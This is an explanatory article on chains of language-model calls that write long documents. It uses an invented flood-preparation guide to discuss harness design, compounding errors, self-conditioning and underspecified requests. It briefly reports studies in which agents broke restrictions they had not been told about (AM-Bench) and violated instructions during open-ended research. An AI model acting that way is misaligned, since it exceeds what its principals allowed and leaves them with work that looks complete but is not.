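# Chains of language-model calls that write a document from a short request: design choices and failures

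## How a chain of model calls writes a document

A chain of language-model calls can turn a request of a sentence or two into a long document, such as a report, a guide, a research paper or a novel. A program sends the model a series of small jobs (settle the purpose, draw up an outline, write section three, criticise section three) and assembles the replies. The person who asked supplies few of the details, often none. Writing is open-ended in that it has many acceptable results, no natural end, and no equivalent of a software test suite to settle whether the result is right. Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, chose writing to study open-ended tasks for much the same reasons, citing its vast range of possible solutions and the subjective standards by which people judge it.

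### The basic terms

A model call is one request to a language model and the text it returns. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes a call as $y = LM_m(c)$, where $m$ is the model, $c$ the context and $y$ the output. The context is all the text the model gets in that call, which can include instructions, source material and earlier drafts. The context window is the maximum length of the context. Engineers measure both in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About 750 English words make 1,000 tokens.

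The formula has no term for memory, so nothing from an earlier call carries over to the next unless a person or a program puts it into $c$.

A chain, or pipeline, is a series of calls in which the output of some calls becomes input to others. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) gives the example of turning blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions. The first call takes the feedback and returns a list of three problems (too much text on the slides, no clear structure, no engagement with the audience). The second step makes a separate call for each problem, which returns suggestions for that problem alone. A last call turns the problems and suggestions into the paragraph. In the paper, a single call to the same model returned a paragraph that was mostly impersonal and lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems.

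The harness is the ordinary program, prompts and files around the model that determine what runs when and what goes into each call. It sends the calls, cuts up the replies and pastes them into the next request. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from armour, through the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, to the scripts programmers use to test software. Its current meaning is unsettled. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) focuses entirely on context, and says a harness should give the model "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading" at every step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts tools, control flow, automatic checks and even the choice of model as parts of the harness.

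De Macedo defines "agent harness" more strictly, as a system with a running loop, tools, active management of the context and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. A program that works through a fixed list of writing calls doesn't meet this definition because it has no running loop. The broader definition is more useful for documents, because some program must decide what goes into each call whether the calls run in a loop or from a fixed list.

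The harness matters much more for some tasks than for others. Pan and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under three versions of the same harness design. The versions scored 36.0, 57.3 and 53.9 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, but all three scored between 46 and 48 per cent on a set of desktop tasks. The version that scored 36.0 per cent came from an automatic search that used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and this mismatch may partly explain the low score. None of the tasks was to write a long document.

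### Fixed sequences and agents

In a fixed sequence, the harness runs the same calls in the same order whatever the replies contain, apart from any checks the programmer has built in. An agent is a model that chooses its own next step and can use tools, which are programs the harness runs at the model's request, such as a web search or a command that saves a file. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, makes the same distinction but calls a fixed sequence a workflow. One of its examples is a chain that writes an outline, checks it against certain criteria, then writes the document from it. The guide recommends workflows when predictability matters and the task is well defined, and agents when nobody can foresee the number of steps.

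An agent is a loop, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one in detail. The harness first loads the standing instructions and the list of tools. It then assembles the context, calls the model and classifies the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context. If the accumulated text has then passed a set size, the harness condenses it before the next round. The loop ends when the model returns a finished answer instead of another tool request. Many builders also add an external stopping rule, and Anthropic gives a maximum number of rounds as the usual example.

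Fixed chains and agents are easy to combine. A step in a fixed chain can be an agent, and an agent can call a fixed chain as a tool.

### The flood guide

Take an invented request: "Write a practical guide to flood preparation for a small coastal town." The result is to be 12,000 words in eight sections of about 1,500 words each:

1. How floods reach the town
2. Alerts and what they mean
3. Insurance and papers
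4. Preparing the house
5. Supplies
6. Leaving the town
7. Staying put when leaving is impossible
8. After the water goes down

A plain fixed chain for this job makes 27 calls. The word counts below are also invented but realistic enough to show the proportions.

| Stage | Calls | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | The request | A goal statement, 150 words |
| Outline | 1 | Request and goal statement | Plans for eight sections, 800 words |
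| Draft | 8 | Goal statement, outline, notes on finished sections | 1,500 words and a 50-word note each |
| Review | 8 | Draft, goal statement, outline | A list of faults, 250 words each |
| Revision | 8 | Draft, its review, the notes | 1,500 words and an updated note each |
| Review of the whole | 1 | All eight sections, goal statement, outline | A list of faults, 500 words |
| Total | 27 | | About 28,000 words |

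The goal statement describes the document's purpose, its readers and what it must achieve. In this example, it might say that the document is for householders who have never seen a flood, in a town of about 4,000 people, and that after reading it they can prepare a house in one weekend and know when and how to leave. The request didn't mention the town's population or the one-weekend limit. The first call made up both, and the other 26 calls build on them.

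Each section plan in the outline includes a guidepost, a written check that is more specific than the goal and that a reviewer can use to judge the section. For example, the guidepost for section 6 might be that it must give a reader without a car a way out of town. The reviewing calls are evaluators, which judge the text but do not write it. In this version, each section is drafted, reviewed and revised before the next one starts, but drafting all eight sections first would take the same number of calls.

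Fewer than half of the words the model produces reach the reader. The chain always stops after call 27. That call returns a list of faults in the whole guide, but nothing in the chain acts on it, so either a person has to fix the faults or the harness has to make more calls.

If an agent replaces the fixed chain, the number of model calls is unknown until the run ends. The agent might search for advice on sandbags, start with the section on leaving, rewrite it twice and never return to section 3. If the fixed chain instead hands each drafting job to an agent that searches the web before writing, there are still 27 jobs but many more model calls.

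### What one drafting call receives and returns

By the time the chain reaches section 6, "Leaving the town", five sections are finished. The harness assembles this context for the drafting call:

- Instructions, 300 words: write section 6 only, about 1,500 words, in plain English, without repeating earlier sections.
- The goal statement, 150 words.
- The whole outline, 800 words, including the guidepost about readers without a car.
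- The state file, 250 words. This is a file that the harness keeps between calls, with notes on decisions, facts already stated and work done. One line in it reads: "Section 2 tells readers to leave at the second alert, not the first."
- The last 200 words of section 5, so that the new text can pick up from there.

That makes 1,700 words, or about 2,300 tokens. The rest of the five finished sections, some 7,300 words, stays out.

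The call returns a draft of 1,500 words and a note for the state file, such as "Section 6 gives the school car park as the pick-up point for buses." The note is part of the hand-off, which is what one call leaves for later calls to use. If a later section gives the harbour as the pick-up point for the same buses, a reviewer can find the contradiction by checking the state file. This chain does no searches, so the claim about the car park has no source, and the state file cannot show whether it is true.

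The line about the second alert shows how much the draft depends on the harness. Without that line, the same call could just as well have told readers to leave at the first alert, and the draft would have read as smoothly.

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) built its drafting prompts for short stories in a similar way. Each prompt began with the facts about setting and characters most relevant to the latest passage, followed by the outline points of earlier parts, a summary of recent passages, the current outline point and the immediately preceding passage, word for word. The idea was that an author needs detail about the last page but only the gist of the first. The prompt and the new passage together had to fit into 1,024 tokens, less than half of what the flood guide's drafting call takes in.

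### Early history

The first of three early landmark studies kept a person inside the chain. In 2022, Wu and colleagues had 20 people write a peer review or make language flashcards, once with a ready-made chain and once with a plain text box, both using Google's LaMDA model. Two raters who did not know which was which preferred the chained result 85 and 80 per cent of the time. But participants often corrected the text between steps, so the figures are weak evidence about a chain that runs unattended. The paper also describes three obstacles. A bad list of problems in the first step spoils every later step. Material that later steps never see, such as the original feedback, can drop out of the result. Related problems are also handled less well in separate calls. For example, a speaker who talks too quietly and fails to engage the audience needs one piece of advice that covers both problems.

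*Re3*, also from 2022, worked without a person. Its program had GPT-3 plan a story and draft several alternative continuations for each passage. Two smaller models, trained to judge coherence and relevance, ranked the continuations, and an editing step built mainly on GPT-3 then tried to correct contradictions in the best one. The stories ran to 2,000–2,500 words. Without these steps, GPT-3 wrote comparison stories of similar length from the premise and as much recent text as fitted in the same context window. Human judges found that 60 per cent of the *Re3* stories had a coherent plot and 64 per cent stayed relevant to the premise, compared with 46 and 44 per cent of the other stories. Removing the planning step or the choice among continuations eliminated much of that gain, while removing the correction step made little difference. The stories still contained contradictions, and some skipped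 parts of their outlines. In one, a character first appears as the boyfriend of the wrong woman. Yang and colleagues nonetheless considered evaluation the greatest barrier to longer stories, because paid human readers were slow, expensive and inconsistent, and no automatic measure could replace them.

Auto-GPT dropped the fixed sequence as well. Significant Gravitas released *Auto-GPT* (2023) in March 2023, promising that it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set" by chaining the outputs of GPT-4. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how it and a similar program, BabyAGI, worked. A first prompt gave GPT-4 the goal and asked for a to-do list, and further prompts had it work through the items one at a time. The lists were mostly reasonable, but GPT-4 carried them out poorly because small early mistakes went uncorrected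 and confused later steps. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task without ever reaching the second. Most users had given up on both programs by the end of 2023. Understanding AI credits the later recovery of agents largely to new training, in which models attempt long tasks and get feedback on whether they succeed.

In 2026, chains of model calls produce complete, formatted documents. *GEIS* (Zhang, Hu and Ou, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to plan, draft, audit and refine articles with pictures and diagrams on 20 Wikipedia topics. A second model gave the best version an average score of 86.95 out of 100. Nous Research's novel *The Second Son of the House of Bells* was produced by an agent that first wrote a chain of scripts, which then generated the fictional world, drafted and revised the chapters, typeset the book and made the cover.

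## Why open-ended writing is hard to keep on track

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that converts dates from one format to another, and supplies 20 tests. The tests measure whether the function works, and the model can stop when all 20 pass. They also expose mistakes, even when the model is confident in its code. If the code crashes on 29 February, for example, the harness adds the error message to the next call's context. Tests can be incomplete, and bad code sometimes passes them, but a request for open-ended writing, such as a flood guide, comes with no tests.

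*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) defines open-ended environments as those with no fixed end state, time horizon or final objective, and adds that nothing is absolutely open-ended. The flood guide is only partly open-ended because it has a set subject and length. Even so, a chain writing it can still go wrong in many ways while every call looks reasonable.

### How the flood guide can go wrong

In the example chain, the goal statement from the first call describes the readers as householders with a weekend to spare. The guide therefore explains buildings insurance and recommends barriers bolted to the door frames, which is sensible advice for people who own their homes. If half the town rents, the guide is of little use to half its readers. The reviewing calls still report a good match, because they compare each draft only with the goal statement, which the chain itself produced.

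The chain also cannot detect when a guide is finished. A model prompted to list faults will nearly always list some, whether the draft is the first or the fifth. One review might ask for more detail on sandbags, and the next might call the expanded section too long. An editor could defend either remark. The example chain ends after 27 calls only because the programmer chose that number, and any chain like it needs a stopping rule.

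The missing outside feedback causes errors that are harder to notice. Section 6 gives the school car park as the pick-up point for buses, and the state file records this. Section 7 then sends people there if they decide to leave after all, and section 8 names it as the place to register for help afterwards. A reviewer compares the three sections and finds that they agree. But the location was never checked against a map, and the car park may be under water in every serious flood. Each repetition makes the claim look better established. Because the chain is a closed loop, with only its own output to work from, its range of ideas can also narrow (semantic collapse).

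### The arithmetic of compounding error

Suppose that each of the 27 calls is sound with probability 0.98, that errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. The guide is sound only if every call is:

$$0.98^{27} \approx 0.58$$

So a model that errs once in 50 calls spoils about 42 guides in 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general form. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a chain of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$, and the length at which the success rate falls to $s$ is

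$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If every call must succeed, and each does so independently with probability $p = 0.98$, the chance of a sound result drops to one half at about 34 calls. With $p = 0.99$, it takes 69. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this arithmetic that a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer chain, though people usually cite it as a reason for pessimism about long chains.

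Both readings depend on the assumptions. In every row of this table the model makes the same average of one error in 50 calls:

| Assumption | Chance of a sound guide |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent, harmful and never repaired | 0.58 |
| Review repairs half of them | 0.76 |
| Three in four are harmless | 0.87 |
| Errors cluster: one guide in ten has a 20 per cent error rate, the other nine have none | 0.90 |

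Clustering makes the largest difference here. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent jobs, in which the model had to get information from simulated web services, repair failed requests and report an answer. If errors were independent, the models' success rates on single jobs would imply that 41.4 per cent of the 20-job chains succeed, but 74.4 per cent did. (Both figures leave out two families of chains, many of which no model could pass.) The failures were also clustered. In 77 per cent of the failed runs, the model did all the work correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and nearly all of those runs came from just two of the simulated services.

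Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, a model that can do the early jobs in a given setting can usually do the later ones. Second, the grading checked only the last job and the earlier jobs that later work depended on, so mistakes in the other jobs didn't count. That leniency doesn't apply to a document, because readers see every section.

Toby Ord changed his mind on the same point. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on research and engineering tasks. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this in the light of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a model with one more parameter, $k$. If $T$ is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the success rate at length $t$ is

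$$2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant when $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is lower. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. At that value, the predicted success rate for a task four times as long as $T$ is 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a constant failure rate. For tasks shorter than $T$, the predicted success rate is lower than under a constant failure rate. Clustered errors would produce the same pattern, because runs that are going badly mostly fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly good ones. Ord warns that another curve fits slightly better and that their predictions differ widely for very short and very long tasks.

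Clustering has a drawback, because the guides that do go wrong can contain many errors. In the last row of the table, the one bad guide in ten contains five or six. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes something similar in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and those runs rarely recovered. The survey calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and says that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

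The other two rows are harder to test. Many errors in a document are harmless, such as a clumsy sentence, and a careless review of a good draft may do no harm. But a mistake in the goal statement reaches all 26 later calls, so an average over calls doesn't show how much the effects of errors differ.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about repair. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through, which in the flood guide would be around call 5, the revision of section 1. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but none of the responses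 removed the error. The study covered only failures, so its figures leave out every run in which a repair worked. They do suggest that a review can find a fault that then stays in the text.

### Errors already in the context

The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant from the first call to the last. Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the program named a word, and the model looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

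The researchers also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model accurately added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong, but scores still fell as the turns went on.

A model's accuracy may fall over a long task because the context grows longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone hardly hurt them. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suspect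 that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, which after a string of mistakes is another mistake.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer ("thinking" models) maintained their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models without this ability did better when the harness showed them only the most recent turns, though this works here because computing a running total requires only those turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results.

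Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside their own task, in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because deciding which step was wrong in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

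Later work casts some doubt on the result for thinking models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 per cent. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, fell from 52 per cent to 18 when it was given one wrong solution. GPT-5 fell only from 89 to 88 per cent on those problems, but from 88 to 82 on the 2025 problems. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers rose.

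The two results may differ because a model keeping a running total can ignore its old answers, as the thinking models in the first experiment did, while a model revising a solution has to read it. The revision calls in the flood guide also have to read earlier work, since each receives a draft and a list of its faults. The list is at least more specific than a bare statement that the draft is wrong.

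*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect in seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the context contained wrong answers, more than 75 per cent of the models' errors repeated them. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, whether or not it was right.

All of these experiments used questions with one correct answer, so how strongly the effect applies to prose is a guess. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experimenters established self-conditioning using invented histories with no environment behind them, so their results cannot separate the effect of an error in the record from that of an error in the environment. A document chain can have both, since an error in section 2 of the flood guide is in the state file and in the finished text. If the harness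 deletes only the note in the state file, the next section may contradict section 2 instead of repeating its mistake.

### Evidence from writing itself

Gooding and colleagues tested models on writing, but only on revising existing documents. They compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 22 public documents, including memos, essays and instructional guides. Each model suggested edits until it had produced 5,750, not counting those a program discarded as too similar to earlier ones.

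To measure diversity, the researchers turned each suggestion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distances between vectors. On five of the documents, the average distance was 0.65 to 0.67 for the models and 0.54 for expert human editors. But the program had forced the models' suggestions apart and not the editors', so this doesn't show that the models had the wider range. The verbs in the suggestions are more informative, because all three models mostly proposed to add, include or explain something, while the editors often wanted to remove, rewrite or replace text.

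About ten raters looked at each of 300 suggestions from three models and picked those they thought would improve the document. They picked significantly fewer of Claude's suggestions than of the other two models'. But the number of suggestions picked varied far more between raters (a variance of 5.6) than between documents (0.1), probably because raters differed in leniency and also disagreed about what makes a text better. When the models were asked which of their own suggestions were good, none of them reliably matched the raters, even when "good" meant only that half the raters approved.

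A chain can carry out edits correctly and still produce a document that people like less. In the last test, each model applied ten successive batches of five edits, and raters compared each version with the original. GPT-4o made small changes and its ratings rose steadily, while Gemini's rose moderately. Claude carried out its edits more correctly than either but received lower ratings, apparently because it added so much text. Across the models, large insertions were associated with lower ratings and large deletions with higher ones.

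Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is only of historical interest, and the newer models may add less. The variation between raters will remain, because it comes from differences between people.

### What stronger models change

Much of this difficulty may well be temporary. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could already carry out 2,176 steps of the running-total task in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and large models that did not reason before answering failed at more than six steps.

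Realistic tasks show the same trend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a human expert and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 5 hours of software work for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

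Stronger models are also more consistent. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. The share of tasks passed all five times was 2 to 4 percentage points below the average success rate for the leading models, and 26 points below it for GPT-5.4-mini.

Some precautions in a harness go out of date when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the context. Opus 4.5 didn't tend to stop early, so the resets became "dead weight". Advice about chains that is based on one model's weakness needs to be tested again on the next model.

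Models have improved more slowly on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR's update included some of these tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested something closer to document writing. Agents investigated research questions from unpublished papers and wrote up their findings, which the papers' original authors reviewed. The agents failed, and their logs showed that they had violated instructions and that some kinds of failure recurred.

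Training is part of the reason. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a reward for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Because open-ended writing lacks a clear measure of success, models improve at it more slowly and each document takes longer to check.

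Better models and tools can still supply some of what the flood guide lacks. An agent with web search could check a flood map and find that the school car park floods every few winters. It could also look up how many people in the town rent, and rewrite the insurance section for renters. But it can't look up whether the guide should be a checklist for one weekend or a thorough manual to keep for reference. Two residents could read the finished guide and disagree about that, and the person who asked for it may not have decided.

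## Turning a short request into a goal and guideposts

Two competent writers could respond to a seemingly clear request, such as "Write a practical guide to flood preparation for a small coastal town", with documents that have very little in common. Even the word "for" is ambiguous, because the guide could be meant for the town's residents or for the council that runs its emergency plan.

| Left open | One reasonable reading | Another |
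|---|---|---|
| Reader | Residents | The council |
| Purpose | Get a house ready this weekend | Look things up for years |
| Scope | The days before a flood | Preparation, the flood and the repairs |
| Length | A two-page checklist | A 12,000-word manual |
| Standard of evidence | General advice from the model's training | A source for every local fact |
| Tone | A friendly leaflet | An official notice |

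Even if each of the six points has only two readings, 64 different guides are possible. The harness can ask the person what they want, have a planning call choose, or leave the choice to each drafting call. Most chains mix these methods, often without the programmer having decided to.

### What people leave out

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what users leave out of their questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked questions of a deep research agent, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations. When a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer, Wen and colleagues compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained something new. Of those 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term,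 and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer, such as a comparison the researcher wanted.

The team then removed the same kinds of detail from test questions and gave both versions to three agents. Removing the scope or the exact terms usually made the reports cover significantly less of what the full question asked for. Removing the preferences did less harm. Some loss is inevitable, since no writer can fully answer a question they haven't seen. But the agents mostly gave no sign that anything was missing. For the two agents whose citations the team could check, the citations were about as accurate as with the full questions, so checking them would not show a reader what the report had left out.

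The agents' searches also contained fewer words from the question and more words that appeared in neither the question nor any document found so far. These new words probably came from the model's training. The homeowners in the flood guide are a guess of this kind, based on the typical audience for flood advice rather than on who lives in this town.

### Leaving the details to the drafting calls

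Leaving the details open takes no effort, and sometimes it works. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for format requirements, but only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

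The drafting calls for the flood guide will therefore probably use sensible headings without instructions. They are much more likely to omit advice for someone who rents, has no car or depends on an electric oxygen machine.

The guesses were also unstable. Results on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as results on stated ones. In the flood guide, each drafting call has a different prompt, so section 3 might address owners while section 5 addresses tenants. Updating the model can also change the guesses. One update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text. The models studied are old, and the stronger ones guessed somewhat better, so current models may do better still.

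Guessing is riskier when the missing detail is a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting file permissions. With full instructions, the agents finished the task and obeyed all the rules in 76.5 per cent of runs. When the instructions omitted the goal, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent, mostly because the agents did not finish. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, the agents finished about as often as with full instructions, but every finished run broke a restriction.

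The tasks included tools that the restrictions ruled out, so the score of zero is lower than most real work would produce. But a missing restriction is harder for the recipient to notice, because the work looks complete, whereas a missing goal often leaves it visibly unfinished. For example, if the council closes the harbour road during floods and the chain's input leaves this out, section 6 may direct people down that road in well-written prose.

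### Asking the person

Models rarely ask the person what they meant, even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 short factual questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, they almost always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant documents to the context made them ask even less.

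Newer agents ask for clarification more often, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped work, it did so 35 per cent of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13 per cent of the time to clarify a vague request. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. How often agents ask also depends on the harness. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions under one harness, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent under the other three. It seems safer to have a separate call list what the request leaves open than to rely on a drafting call to stop and ask.

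*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether asking the user questions improves a report. It shortened 100 detailed research requests, each paired with a finished report, by 10 to 90 per cent. Seven models then wrote reports from the shortened requests, with and without the chance to ask questions. Another model played the user and based its answers on the finished report. Asking questions raised the average score by 6.39 points on a 100-point scale. The score rose in 74.4 per cent of cases and fell in 19.9 per cent.

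The score measures how closely the new report resembles the finished one, so it shows whether the model found out what this user wanted but is weak evidence that the report is accurate. The simulated user always had an answer ready, which real people often don't. In a check on ten tasks, answers from two people raised the score by 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the simulated user. The cost of a report rose from 47 to 59 cents with GPT-5.1 and from 99 cents to $2.22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

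Early questions seem to help most. For the two models that Feng and colleagues tested stage by stage, one round of questions during planning helped more than up to three rounds during the research. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly by withholding one piece of information from each task and supplying it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of actions. On short tasks with software tools, agents that knew the goal from the start succeeded at least once in three attempts 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for agents that never learned it. The success rate was 78 per cent when agents received the goal after a tenth of the expected actions, 50 per cent after three tenths, and 39 per cent after seven tenths, which was no better than never receiving it.

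That steep decline appeared in only one of three sets of tasks, and the evidence for it comes from 18 combinations of model and task. When the agents repaired code, learning the goal after nine tenths of the work still raised success from 46 to 71 per cent. On simulated office work, when the agents learned the goal made no clear difference.

A document is probably closer to the code, because the chain can rewrite it, but rewriting takes more calls. In the flood guide, a tenth of the work is done by the third call, which drafts section 1. If the person mentions before then that half the town rents, the chain has to change only the goal statement and the outline. If they mention it after call 20, six finished sections may need changes. A question about one local fact can wait longer. The chain doesn't need the buses' departure point until call 18, which drafts section 6, unless an earlier section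 mentions it.

The form of the questions matters too. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, from 2025, found that better clarifying questions went with better final reports, although an easy request could make both better. *Mind2Report* (2026), a system that writes commercial reports, limits itself to three questions about missing details and offers two or three possible answers to each. *LHAW* (2026), a set of deliberately incomplete tasks, counts several habits as faults: repeating a question, asking for something already in the request, and asking many questions for little gain. For the flood guide, three questions would cover most of what only the person can know:

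1. Is the guide for homeowners, for everyone in the town including tenants, or for the council?
2. Will people work through it once, or keep it for reference?
3. Does the town have an emergency plan that the guide must follow? If so, please attach it.

The last question is there because it asks about restrictions, which agents in the *AM-Bench* tests seldom asked about.

In *Why long-running tasks autonomously carried out by agentic AI aren't the future*, Johnson (2025), who writes software documentation, argues that most documentation work needs human decisions throughout, so no set of questions at the start would be enough. Johnson describes adapting a page for a new API. Halfway through, the engineers reported that the new API didn't distinguish between two kinds of value, so two tables had to become one. Johnson then had to decide which names to keep where the tables disagreed, and later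 noticed that the draft mentioned an item that didn't exist. Johnson thinks the jobs that suit an unattended agent are mostly checks for things like broken links, bad grammar and outdated terms. Two such jobs fixed more than 70 small faults in an hour or two.

This is one writer's experience, and Johnson admits to a likely bias, since the conclusion protects Johnson's own job. Some of the example also depends on the tools of 2025. An agent that reads the API reference could find the non-existent item without help, though the engineers would still have to tell it that they wanted the tables merged. The argument is strongest for documents whose subject changes during the writing, or that several people have to approve. A general flood guide needs fewer such decisions, but the council could still move the pick-up point halfway through the job, so the chain needs a way to take in the change.

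### Letting a planning call decide

Often nobody is available to answer questions, or the person would rather see a proposal than fill in a form. In either case, a planning call can make the decisions once, before any drafting. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness of this kind that built software with three agents. The planner wrote a specification, the generator wrote the code, and the evaluator tested the running program and listed its faults.

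An earlier version of the harness needed a detailed specification from the user. The new planner wrote the full specification itself from a request of one to four sentences. It was told to be ambitious about scope but to keep to the product's purpose and broad technical design. The engineer who built the harness feared that a wrong technical detail in the specification would cause errors in everything built from it. The specification therefore defined what the agents had to deliver, and the agents worked out how to deliver it.

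In one run, a one-sentence request asked for a tool to make retro video games and named four features. The planner expanded it to 16 features over ten stages, adding sound, animation and a way to share finished games. A single agent given the same sentence produced a game maker in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced one that worked, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect, because the harness also differed in several other ways. When the engineer later tried a newer model without the planner, the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. This is better evidence that planning helps, though it comes from one engineer's judgement of an unstated number of runs.

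The instruction to be ambitious suits documents less well than programs. Extra features often make a program more useful, but in the editing experiment by Gooding and colleagues, large insertions were associated with lower ratings. A planner told to be ambitious might add a chapter on the history of the sea wall to the flood guide. A goal statement for a document should therefore also specify what to leave out.

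A planning call keeps its decisions consistent and in one place, unlike eight drafting calls that each guess separately. A person can read its 150 words in a minute and correct "homeowners" to "residents". But a written guess can still be wrong. In three of four comparisons by Wen and colleagues, reports in which the agent stated its assumptions lost more quality than reports in which it noticed nothing missing. This is probably because agents noticed missing information mainly when the gap was large.

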